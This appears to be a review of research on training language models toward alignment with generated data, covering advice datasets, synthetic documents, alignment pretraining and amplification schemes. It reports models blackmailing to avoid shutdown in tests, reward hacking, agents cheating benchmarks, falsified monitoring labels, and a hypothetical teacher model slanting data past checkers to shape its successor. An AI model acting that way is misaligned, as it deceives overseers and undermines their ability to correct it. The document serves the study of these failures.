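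They then added instructions during generation and removed them before training. They tried separate instructions about honesty, transparency, uncertainty, respect for rules and deference to people, and one that combined several of these themes. The combined instruction, which worked best, described an assistant that opposes deception, argues openly against rules it finds unjust, and leaves the final decision to people. Training on transcripts generated with it lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%.

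Two sample transcripts suggest what changed. Without the added instruction, an AI that assesses damaged ships refuses to sabotage a rival system, but writes mostly about ship safety and what the rival's success would mean for its own goals. With the instruction, an AI deciding whether to change performance records points out that this would be falsification, and plans to challenge the unfair measure through proper channels. A filter that checks only whether the assistant misbehaved would keep both transcripts, because it doesn't measure what the instruction improved.

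Adding a harmful instruction can also make good training data more effective. Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to stop at nothing to reach its goals before the model's well-behaved responses during training, and report that this lowered the misalignment rate more than training without the instruction. The student learned to behave well even when told to be ruthless. This reverses the usual form of context distillation, which uses a helpful instruction to generate the data and leaves it out when training the student.

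### The "difficult advice" dataset

Training on near-copies of a test has an obvious drawback. If the model learns only how to handle that kind of scenario, the test stops being informative while the underlying problem remains. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user, and not the AI, faces the temptation. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks Claude for advice. Their procedure has six steps:

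1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why, into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are moderately high.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, using guidance about common faults.
5. Generate a first response with an added instruction that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
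6. Have Claude review the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

In one randomly chosen example, the user is a security architect for the Pacific Northwest power grid. The architect's staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, a rule the company made after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019. Attackers now move faster than the staff can approve a response, and the architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%.

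The finished reply leaves the choice of a number to the people responsible for running the grid and perhaps to regulators. It asks why the 2019 response went wrong and whether anyone has fixed the cause. It also proposes letting the system act immediately when a measure is minor and easy to undo, while people keep control of the more dangerous ones. The conversation involves weighing an urgent goal against human oversight, as the office AI must do in the blackmail test, but it doesn't involve blackmail or an AI facing shutdown.

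Much of the guidance for step 4 is about making prompts realistic. Early drafts often had users who introduced themselves by name, explained too much and organised their messages too neatly. Some users claimed that Claude had tools it plainly lacked, so Claude spent its reply correcting the claim instead of addressing the dilemma. A developer who improves a model through its dataset has to fix this sort of fault too, because a student trained on many such replies may learn to dispute the premises of questions.

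Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the drafts and the rewrites, and was also the model that Anthropic then trained. The team chose it over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove. These were the results on the honeypots:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, safe responses only | 30 million | 15% |
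| Test-like scenarios, best added instruction | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset thus matched the test-like data with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. In their introduction, Kutasov and colleagues give the misalignment rate of the model trained on advice as zero, but the 19-fold reduction they credit to the final step implies about 1%. This model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of situations. It beat the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of test-like data.

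The trained model's written reasoning also changed. By default, models that chose blackmail often called it an ethical grey area and then cited the importance of their assigned goal. After training on the advice, the model in the Kyle scenario went through five options, rejected blackmail as a breach of privacy, and accepted the shutdown because the company had properly authorised it. These explanations appeared in the visible response because Anthropic had turned off the model's separate thinking mode.

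The team tested which steps mattered by leaving some out. Without step 4, which rewrites the prompts, the misalignment rate was 2%, too close to the full process's rate to distinguish from chance. Without step 6, which rewrites the responses, the rate was 19%. Almost all of the benefit therefore depended on Claude rereading its responses with the constitution in its context.

This result is a little surprising given the test-like data, where an added instruction was enough to bring the misalignment rate down to about 3%. The advice responses also had an added instruction, in step 5, but without the rewrite the rate stayed close to the original 22%. The instructions were worded differently, which may account for some of the difference. It is also possible that Claude's first drafts of advice were already sensible but didn't explain the principles behind them, and that the rewrite added those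 explanations.

Kutasov and colleagues think the dataset works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. The experiment only partly supports this. Rewriting can change the recommendation, the reasons and the tone at once, so leaving out the whole step doesn't separate their effects. A more direct test would keep the recommendations the same and remove only the reasons.

The result is still impressive evidence for the wider view. A model that misbehaved in more than a fifth of the tests produced the data that almost stopped it from misbehaving, without a stronger model to imitate. It received a written account of good behaviour, a calmer setting in which to apply it, and a chance to revise. However, Anthropic made the data, trained the model and ran the tests, and the main tests covered only three kinds of harmful act. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers'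 models may respond differently. The same report describes training on articles and stories about Claude's values, which works rather differently.

### Models that choose the data

In the advice project, people designed the procedure and Claude carried it out, but models can also do some of the design. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to fix ten problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and the leaking of private information. The agents read earlier research, proposed a fix, trained the model for about half an hour and checked how its scores changed. They repeated this for up to 48 hours.

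Most of these fixes specified a training method as well as a dataset. For models that sought power, for example, 95% of the proposals trained on pairs of better and worse responses. The rules didn't allow the agents to copy from a stronger model, and 74% of the proposals used text generated by the model under repair. For flattery, 98% trained the model on its own answers that contained no flattery.

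The best fixes reduced all ten problems, including on tests that the agents had never seen. But when Chen and colleagues restricted either the training objective or the data, the objective mattered more. Larger datasets didn't improve the scores, whereas Anthropic's test-like data had worked better in larger amounts. These findings suggest that the dataset isn't always the best place to intervene. But the experiments used small models and very short training runs, so the findings may not apply to larger projects.

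In a separate experiment, the agent could change only the data. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and asked it to reduce all ten problems at once. The checkpoint had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples, which Sonnet 5 built from simple templates and public datasets. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training.

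The seven-point gap probably makes the small dataset look somewhat better than it is. Sonnet 5 used the audit to choose among its attempts, so the winning score may be partly due to luck, and the audit covered only the ten problems it was trying to fix. Agents can also target a test more directly. In the small-model experiments, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In ten of those, the agent had built training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the ten reached the top three on its leaderboard.

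## The case for teaching values through written documents

Most of the datasets described so far consist of examples of conduct, such as a frank reply about a bakery or careful advice to an engineer. Some researchers think developers should change what a model reads about AI and about itself before training it on conduct. They have a model write documents, such as articles, lecture transcripts and stories, that resemble ordinary pretraining text. Synthetic document finetuning means training an existing model on these documents. Some developers add them during pretraining instead.

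### Why good examples may not be enough

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 replies in which an assistant points out the biggest weakness of someone's plan. A model trained on them might learn to care whether the plan succeeds, or just to open with a criticism. Both lessons fit the dataset, but the resulting models would respond differently to a user who shares a eulogy she will read at her father's funeral in an hour. Only the model that learned to open with a criticism would start by pointing out the weakest paragraph.

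Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of the problem. Write m₁ for caring, m₂ for mere criticism and D for the examples:

P(m₁ | D) / P(m₂ | D) = [P(D | m₁) / P(D | m₂)] × [P(m₁) / P(m₂)]

Both motives predict the examples equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1. If mere criticism was four times as likely as caring before finetuning, it is still four times as likely after 10,000 examples. Documents that explain why the assistant is frank could change the other ratio before finetuning begins. Training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) starts from much the same idea, that examples often leave the intended lesson open, especially when it involves complex principles.

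Another argument concerns situations that safety training never covered. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail by Claude 4 models: training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might have left a gap. They favour the last explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, while in the blackmail test the model acts on its own through a company's email. They suggest that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it in line with its pretraining text. They think it most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction stories, many of which show AIs behaving badly.

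One of their experiments fits this explanation. In a test where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently improved a character called Claude more than the model's idea of AIs in general. The model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was named Claude.

The two arguments support using somewhat different documents. If examples don't establish the motive behind a behavior, the documents should explain the developer's reasons, but if the model falls back on what it expects of AIs, they should describe many AIs that behave well.

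### Making a corpus from a short specification

A constitution or model spec is at most the length of a short book, and a model needs to meet its ideas many times in many forms. Kutasov and colleagues expand theirs in five steps:

1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. Claude divides each type into subtypes, which gives several thousand. One example is a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress.
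3. Claude drafts several documents for each subtype, with the constitution in its context. Writing several at once helps to keep them different from one another.
4. A new instance of Claude reviews each draft against the constitution and rewrites it.
5. Claude scores the finished documents for consistency with the constitution, and the team keeps only the good ones.

The prompts forbid the documents from including any details about the world that aren't in the constitution, because a model trained on invented experts and events may repeat them. They also forbid dates, links and a list of names that Claude would otherwise overuse, such as Chen, Johnson and Sarah. Some documents are neutral about the constitution or criticise it, as real articles would. But any quotation from Claude must fit the constitution, since the student could learn from a bad one that Claude behaves badly.

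Kutasov and colleagues tried several styles of document. The styles that worked best were imitations of internet text and open-ended discussions like those a student might write about their country's constitution. The team thinks this is because such writing explores the constitution's details instead of presenting it as a list of orders.

Developers usually mix the finished documents with ordinary text so that the model still trains on other material. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a typical corpus of about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, mixed with an equal amount of standard pretraining text. One Claude model generated the ideas for the documents and a smaller one wrote them.

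Training a model on documents about a behaviour can change how often the model does it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) describes early experiments using documents that discussed whether Claude tends to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. The documents contained no demonstrations, but they made the model reward hack more or less often, depending on their content. According to *Social Priors* (2026), researchers have since used synthetic documents to teach models facts about the world, their own training and how AI systems behave.

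The technique doesn't always work. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that it often implants genuine beliefs, which the model applies to related questions and keeps when challenged, but that it sometimes fails. The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They were meant to stop a model that later learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned in other ways, but they did not prevent that broader misalignment.

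### Documents about AI during pretraining

Tice and colleagues pretrained their 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch so they could control all the text about AI in the training data. They first had Claude Opus 4.5 turn writing on AI safety into 4,174 test questions. Each describes a situation and offers a good action and a tempting bad one. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

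For 2,671 of these questions, other models wrote thousands of documents each, including news articles, research papers and film plots, about AIs in similar situations. In one set the AI chooses the good action, and the text explains why it avoided the bad one. In the other set it chooses the bad action. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook. They then added one set or the other to 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, at about 1% of the total. For comparison, they trained another model on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. These are the shares of questions on which each model chose the bad action before post-training:

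| Reading about AI | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a weak preference for good behaviour. The negative documents removed that preference on the questions they matched and had no effect on the others, which is fairly weak evidence that stories about AI behaving badly make models behave badly. The positive documents had a much larger effect, but their result on the matching questions is weaker evidence than it looks because the model had in effect read the right answer to each question thousands of times. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is better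 evidence, although those questions have the same format and cover similar dangers.

Adding good examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues point out that the model trained on the filtered text had read almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations. The good examples often describe an AI that considers a bad action and rejects it, which gives the model something to apply.

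All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the positive documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on the negative documents now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model already represents clearly. Negative documents caused a lasting increase in bad choices only in versions that received them late in pretraining. The positive documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

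In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tried the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of its 2025 reasoning model o4-mini. Researchers trained the model on 340 million tokens of either the positive or the negative documents, then on reasoning, mathematics and code, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked as expected, with smaller differences. On most conversational tests, models trained on the positive and negative documents had similar scores, at least as good as those of a model trained on neither. On tests of agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

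OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to the model, and so easier for later training to correct. If this is right, some of the benefit comes from the documents' subject rather than from the good behavior they show. The experiment used only fictional scenarios, but OpenAI remains interested in other kinds of documents, including ones that teach a model its own specification.

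Researchers also disagree about how early in training a model should start reading these documents. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining. After post-training, the model trained this way chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had read such documents throughout pretraining. Adding the documents late takes much less compute, since a developer can try several sets of them on one pretrained model.

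Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a larger advantage from starting early. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, including every document that a classifier rated as harmful. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on the preceding text in light of a constitution. A model that got the same comments only at the end of pretraining followed the constitution less well. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, it did no better than a model trained without comments. The early model's lead on these dilemmas grew from about 4 points to 19 when the team increased the model size from 1.7 billion parameters to 3 billion and used five times as much text. Adding the comments late was enough to help the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

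These findings may be compatible. Tice and colleagues' documents describe choices much like those in the test, and a model can probably learn that kind of lesson late, while Minder and colleagues tested whether a model applied general values to new dilemmas. Another possible reason to start early is that a model that already has a clear idea of itself as an AI in training might learn from the documents only what its developers want to see.

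### The same examples, different values

Li and colleagues tested the argument about motives by finetuning two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on the same chats, in which an assistant prefers certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Either a liking for affordable things or a liking for American things would explain these preferences. Before this finetuning, they trained one copy on documents about a specification that gave affordability as the reason, and the other on documents about a specification that gave loyalty to America as the reason.

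The copies generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, areas the chats never mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the values less strongly, so the documents worked best when examples followed them.

This is the cleanest evidence for the view, because the examples were identical and only the documents the models read differed. Cheese preferences are harmless, though, and no earlier training had pushed these models toward opposing preferences. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on a test related to Anthropic's blackmail scenario. In this test, the AI can leak secrets or endanger an employee to stop the company from replacing it.

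They wrote a specification about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Two models read 41 million tokens of documents about it and then trained on simple conversations that followed it. The comparison method, based on OpenAI's deliberative alignment, left out the documents but included written reasoning in the conversations. These are the misalignment rates:

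| Model | At the start | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to these results. Adding the documents also reduced the number of conversations needed. On Qwen2.5-32B, the combination matched finetuning alone with about one fortieth of the conversations, although this comparison doesn't count the documents themselves.

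Li and colleagues found that finetuning with written reasoning caught up with the document-based method on Qwen3-32B as they increased the number of conversations towards 80,000. Both methods brought misalignment close to zero, so the test could no longer show a difference. The advantage of the documents might disappear in the much heavier post-training that large companies use, and only harder tests could settle this. Examples of conduct can also generalise widely without such documents. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of tests, including in areas outside its training.

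Developers can also use the method to compare specifications by experiment. Li and colleagues wrote one specification with five bare rules, a second that added the reasons for each rule, and a third, equal in length to the second, that added detailed subrules instead. Both additions reduced misalignment and what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

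That favours giving reasons, but *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found little difference between constitutions with and without reasons when it compared them on one model of 20 billion parameters. The constitution with reasons derived honesty and the avoidance of harm from loyalty to America, and a model may learn less from reasons that have so little to do with the rules.

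### Constitution documents and stories for Claude

Kutasov and colleagues used both kinds of text to train Claude models. They began with stories, to change how a model expects AIs in general to behave. They gave a pretrained model Claude's constitution and had it write fiction about AIs that behave accordingly. They then trained another model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chats. This model misbehaved significantly less often on the honeypot tests than a model trained without the stories, although the stories were not about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests.

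They then added documents about the constitution itself. With a large, carefully made set of documents and an emphasis on positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the set grew to 350 million tokens, the largest size they tried.

About 12,000 of the later stories also showed characters with good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries, dealing with self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. A narrator describes what the character thinks and feels, which is hard to do in a chat transcript. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work as well.

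Researchers tested whether documents were the best format by turning each one into a chat in which a user asks a suitable question and the assistant replies with a lightly reworded version of the document. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

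Kutasov and colleagues think this is because a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining, while chats mainly teach it how to use those facts. A chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts could teach the model either that the facts are true or that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject. They don't claim to understand the effect fully.

A model could memorise the constitution without acting on it. But across many experimental models, those that recalled more of the constitution also tended to do better on open-ended questions and to blackmail less, which makes pure memorisation unlikely. The models with better recall had generally been trained on more documents, however, so the correlation doesn't show that knowing the constitution improved their behaviour.

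The team couldn't get the trained models to answer "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" the same way. The difference remained after the team added chats with excellent answers about values, and it also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. Kutasov and colleagues take it as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character called Claude. Documents can give a model detailed knowledge of how Claude behaves, but that knowledge makes the model safer only to the extent that the model acts as Claude.

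The documents appear to use tokens less efficiently than the difficult advice dataset, which had only 3 million tokens, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different tests and started from different rates. Kutasov and colleagues use both kinds of data, and report that the benefits add up and last through a later stage of reinforcement learning.

### Dearnaley's fully synthetic dataset

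In *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024), Roger Dearnaley takes the idea much further and proposes training a model only on synthetic text. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that simple methods with a lot of data and computation have usually beaten clever engineering in AI.

Dearnaley starts from the fact that pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, including their deceit and pursuit of power. Laws and police keep this behaviour in check among people, and he thinks they could probably do the same for AIs of human ability but would fail against far more capable ones. He also doesn't trust post-training to fix the problem, because it makes bad behaviour less likely without removing the model's ability to do it. He cites a mathematical result that if a model is still capable of a behaviour, some prompt can make that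 behaviour likely, and post-training can only make the necessary prompt longer.

The simplest remedy would be a dataset in which every character cares about the good of all humanity. Dearnaley rejects this because the model would never have read about real people. When it met them, it might think they were impostors or try to change their nature.

His actual proposal keeps realistic people in the dataset but separates them from the AIs with special markers, which surround everything an AI says, does or thinks. The AIs always act for the good of humanity, and whenever a person does something selfish and harmful, an AI narrator explains what is wrong with it. An AI can quote a person inside another pair of markers, but it stops before the quotation reveals anything dangerous. When the trained model is used, a program starts its output with the AI's opening marker and ends the output if the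 model closes that marker. The model can therefore predict what a mugger would say, but it can write as the mugger only inside a quotation.

The cost would be high. Dearnaley estimates that an AI of human ability might need up to a quadrillion tokens, about as much text as ten billion books. At $10,000 a book, human authors would charge $100 trillion. With models doing the work, he allows for about ten passes through the text, a quarter of them for writing and the rest for checking. At mid-2024 prices, the average cost was $3.75 per million tokens:

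10 × 10¹⁵ tokens × $3.75 per 10⁶ tokens ≈ $40 billion

Dearnaley compares this with roughly $100 billion for the training run. Later experiments suggest that a developer might get some of the benefit for much less. Synthetic text made up about 1% of the training data in Tice and colleagues' experiment, and comments made up about half a percent in Minder and colleagues'. The latter is also the closest test of Dearnaley's design so far, since every harmful document gets a comment with a marker before it. But it gives little support to his hope that developers could do without post-training, because the benefits shrank when post-training didn't match the character from the comments.

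Dearnaley doesn't expect perfection, but he calculates that if a model acts on human motives 1% of the time, a majority of three such models would be right about 99.97% of the time. He acknowledges that this holds only if the models fail independently, but models trained on the same dataset are likely to share its mistakes.

Dearnaley's choice of goal is also open to dispute. An AI that serves humanity's well-being would lie or use force if it judged this best for everyone, and would let its developers shut it down only if they persuaded it first. He considers this an advantage. Claude's constitution puts much more weight on human oversight, and a developer who agrees with it could write a similar dataset in which the AIs always accept being shut down.

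A model would have to write almost all of this text, and Dearnaley assumes that this model would not be fully aligned, so most of his ten passes are for grading, editing and cross-checking. He still expects flaws to get through, but hopes that the resulting model would be close enough to the goal to help design a better successor.

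## The sceptical view: generated data inherit their maker's faults

In Dearnaley's plan, as in Christiano's, an imperfect model writes or checks most of the data for its successor. Sceptics doubt that more rounds or more reviewers can make this safe. The student learns from text that its teacher could produce and its checker would accept, so nothing in the process stops it from learning a fault that the teacher and checker share.

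### Small losses over many rounds

One critic of Christiano's proposal argues that every distillation loses a little reliability and that these losses compound. If a model keeps 99% of its reliability in each round, about 61% is left after fifty rounds (0.99⁵⁰).

This is why the critic prefers one very large amplification step, for which imitations of perhaps 100 or 1,000 top researchers might be enough. To save computation, the critic suggests training another model to estimate what the whole group would conclude without running each member, much as a physicist can calculate the gravity of a distant gas cloud without adding up the pull of each atom.

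But training this second model would require examples from running the computation-heavy system in full, which the critic concedes could be a problem. Christiano's rounds avoid most of that computation because the copies have already learned the answers to the smaller questions.

The figure of 61% also holds only if no round repairs answers that an earlier one spoiled. If each round also repairs 10% of the faulty answers, the faulty share levels off at about 9%, much as the share of flattering replies did with an imperfect reviser. So the argument is serious, but much weaker if something in the loop finds old mistakes.

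### Voting among copies

Christiano described the compounding problem himself in 2016. His remedy, reliability amplification, has several copies of the model make each decision. In the simplest version, three copies answer and the majority wins. If each fails independently with probability ε, the majority fails with probability

3ε² − 2ε³

For ε = 1%, this is about 0.03%, which gives Dearnaley's 99.97%. If each round lost only that much, fifty rounds would leave 98.5% of the original reliability.

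Most of the tasks Christiano has in mind don't have one right answer on which the sound copies will agree. In his fuller version, the three copies therefore discuss the question, each proposes an action, and each approves the proposals it finds acceptable. The program picks at random among the most approved. When one copy has gone wrong, the other two have to recognise a good proposal more often than they would by chance. In a case Christiano gives where they can't, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, each copy picks at random, and copies with different good answers can't recognise each other's as good. Voting then can't push the failure rate below 1%.

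Long plans are harder still, because three copies may propose the same first step as part of different plans. Choosing one of those plans leaves the rest of the work to a single copy. To keep the protection of a vote, the copies would need a shared plan that any of them could continue.

Discussion also leaves each copy less time to think, so the procedure trades some ability for reliability. Let capability amplification add Δ′ to the model's ability and multiply its failure rate by R′. Let reliability amplification divide the failure rate by R and cost Δ in ability. Some mixture of the two improves both qualities when

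Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, capability amplification might add ten points to the model's ability and make failures ten times as common, while voting subtracts three points and makes failures 33 times rarer. Applying each once leaves the model seven points more able and about three times more reliable. Christiano considers the condition plausible but not certain, and the numbers are hard to estimate for a task like planning a transit system.

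Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding sceptic about AI alignment, objected to the whole scheme on related grounds in a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thought Christiano's answers each dealt with one difficulty and tended to make others worse, and he could not see a concrete version in which everything worked at once.

Even good figures depend on the copies failing independently, and copies of one model have the same weights. Suppose half of the 1% failure rate comes from questions that every copy gets wrong. Voting removes nearly all the other failures but none of these, so the majority still fails about 0.5% of the time, 17 times as often as it would with independent copies. Over fifty rounds, reliability falls to 78%. Voting is meant for a model that can occasionally fail on any question. Christiano treats questions that a model reliably gets wrong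 as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

The people in the loop can share a fault too. In a discussion of Christiano's tree, one participant asked what would happen if linguists had misunderstood some concept that translators need. Everyone in the tree would have learned the same mistake, so adding more people wouldn't help. Complaints about the finished translation might reveal a problem, but someone would still have to find which of an enormous number of steps had caused it, after training had turned those steps into weights. Christiano would add the failure to a store of experience that later decisions draw on, rather than try to trace the fault. That seems sensible, but it requires somebody to notice that the translation is bad.

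### Errors that follow a rule

*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to go fatally wrong, claims that human raters make systematic errors that a short description could capture. For instance, they might prefer answers that sound confident. A model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly would learn this preference too.

A small calculation shows why regular errors could be worse than random ones. Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of replies. They choose the better reply in 98% of pairs, and in the remaining 2% they choose a worse one because it sounds more confident. A learner could conclude that raters choose the better reply with occasional slips, or that they choose the better reply unless the other sounds much surer. The first account has to treat 200 choices as chance. The information it leaves unexplained is

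10,000 × (−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98) ≈ 1,400 bits

That is about 175 characters of plain text, and a sentence about confidence can be shorter. A learner that chooses the shortest complete account of the data would therefore include the rater's bias in what "better" means. If the rater's errors were random, no short sentence would predict them, and the learner would choose the first account.

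A systematic error in generated data produces cases where the wrong label is the most common, so evidence from random errors doesn't help much here. Optimists point out that image classifiers have learned to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, which worked as long as the correct label was still the most common one for each digit.

In the comments on *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, one reader raised this objection to Dearnaley's dataset. The reader argued that people would make predictable errors in writing it, even if they worked with language models. The reader allowed that a student model might ignore the errors and learn the more natural concept the writers intended, but the developer would then be relying on how the student happens to generalise rather than on the data.

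Dearnaley granted that the dataset would contain such errors, and added that every method based on human feedback or design has the same problem. He was much less worried that the student would misunderstand what the dataset was meant to teach. He argued that language models already understand vague human concepts well, and that a quadrillion tokens all about human well-being would leave little doubt about which concept the writers meant.

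Dearnaley's main answer, though, is that the first model doesn't have to be perfect. A model that mostly cares about people would want its successor to care about them more reliably, and could re-edit the training set to that end. This works only if the model accepts the argument that, because people made it to serve their purposes, it should keep learning what they value rather than copy its present goals into its successor. Dearnaley reported that GPT-4 knew all the facts involved and could usually combine a few of them at each step, but made mistakes and couldn't complete the whole argument. Newer models can probably follow it, but they may not act on it.

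The reader replied that a model trained on systematic errors is less likely to help find them. This seems true of only some faults. Claude Sonnet 4 could improve its own drafts of advice because it could compare them with the constitution. But a model that mistakes confidence for accuracy would approve confident answers in every review. Dearnaley's process can repair faults that the model can recognise in its own answers. To find the others, someone has to check the answers against something outside the loop, which is easy for train times but hard for questions about human well-being.

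Another reader would have people keep correcting the AI throughout its development instead of trusting it to converge on humanity's values. This provides a check from outside the model, but it doesn't remove errors that those people share.

### A teacher with aims of its own

The errors described so far are mistakes about what people want. A teacher model might also have acquired a goal that its developers never intended, and it would then be writing training data for its successor. Suppose a model prefers to stay in service, and its developer has it write 50,000 replies to questions about office software.

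A model's preference could leak into the data it generates without any plan, whether or not the model has information that a student will be trained on that data. For example, when users ask whether to replace an old system, the replies might lean slightly towards keeping it. A leak requires only that the preference affects the text, the checker accepts the text, and the student picks up the preference in training. The preference might even be passed on through replies with no visible connection to it.

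Deliberate influence requires much more of the teacher:

- It has to care what a later model will value, and not just about its present task.
- It has to realise that these replies will become training data.
- It has to predict which replies would move a student in the direction it wants.
- It has to keep the slant subtle enough to get past the checker.
- It has to do this across thousands of separate sessions, with no memory of the others.

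The last requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because copies of one model may independently arrive at the same plan when given similar prompts. The slanted text would not have to make up much of the data either. Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices considerably with documents that made up about 1% of the pretraining data, although those documents stated their lesson openly.

In case studies listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in July 2026, frontier models from several developers sabotaged code and falsified labels for AI monitoring. False labels are similar to slanted training data, because a checker's verdicts decide what a student learns from. But the listing gives no evidence that any of these models was trying to shape a successor. Sabotage of that kind would be much harder to undo.

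The more slanted documents a teacher must produce, the more likely the developer is to catch one. If it takes 200 to have an effect and a checker has a 2% chance of spotting each, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. One clear case would make the developer suspect the rest. The calculation fails if the checker is a copy of the teacher with the same goal, or if the slant lies in the overall balance of the documents and no single one looks wrong. Developers therefore have good reason to use a different model as the checker, ideally one with a different training history.

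Christiano's answer is to start with a model so weak that a person can easily supervise it. As the model improves, the person supervises with the help of several copies, in the hope that together they always stay ahead of the model in training. A teacher would then never be clever enough to deceive the system that checks it. But each round depends on the one before, so an unwanted goal that appears in round 20 and escapes notice will be present among the helpers in round 21. Voting among copies would then offer little protection. Christiano says his scheme fails outright if a bad copy is much more capable than the good ones, because it can choose errors too subtle for them to anticipate.

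A developer with good evidence that a teacher isn't sabotaging its data still has to ask whether the data are right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a programme in which AI agents do the research needed to judge whether the next generation of agents is safe. It argues that the resulting assessment could be catastrophically misleading even if none of the agents is scheming.

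### A student that recognises fabricated text

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how a model interprets the generated data it is trained on. Its author thinks that synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs may work on moderately capable models but do harm once a model understands its own situation, though he or she calls the idea speculative.

Language models are good at guessing from a text's style who or what wrote it. The training data also contain reviews and quotations of real novels, but no other text in the data refers to the synthetic stories. The author cites evidence from Krasheninnikov and colleagues that pretrained models detect a document's quality and absorb its content accordingly. A capable model might therefore recognise the stories as fabrications, and its personality would have to fit the fact that its developers had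 trained it on so many of them.

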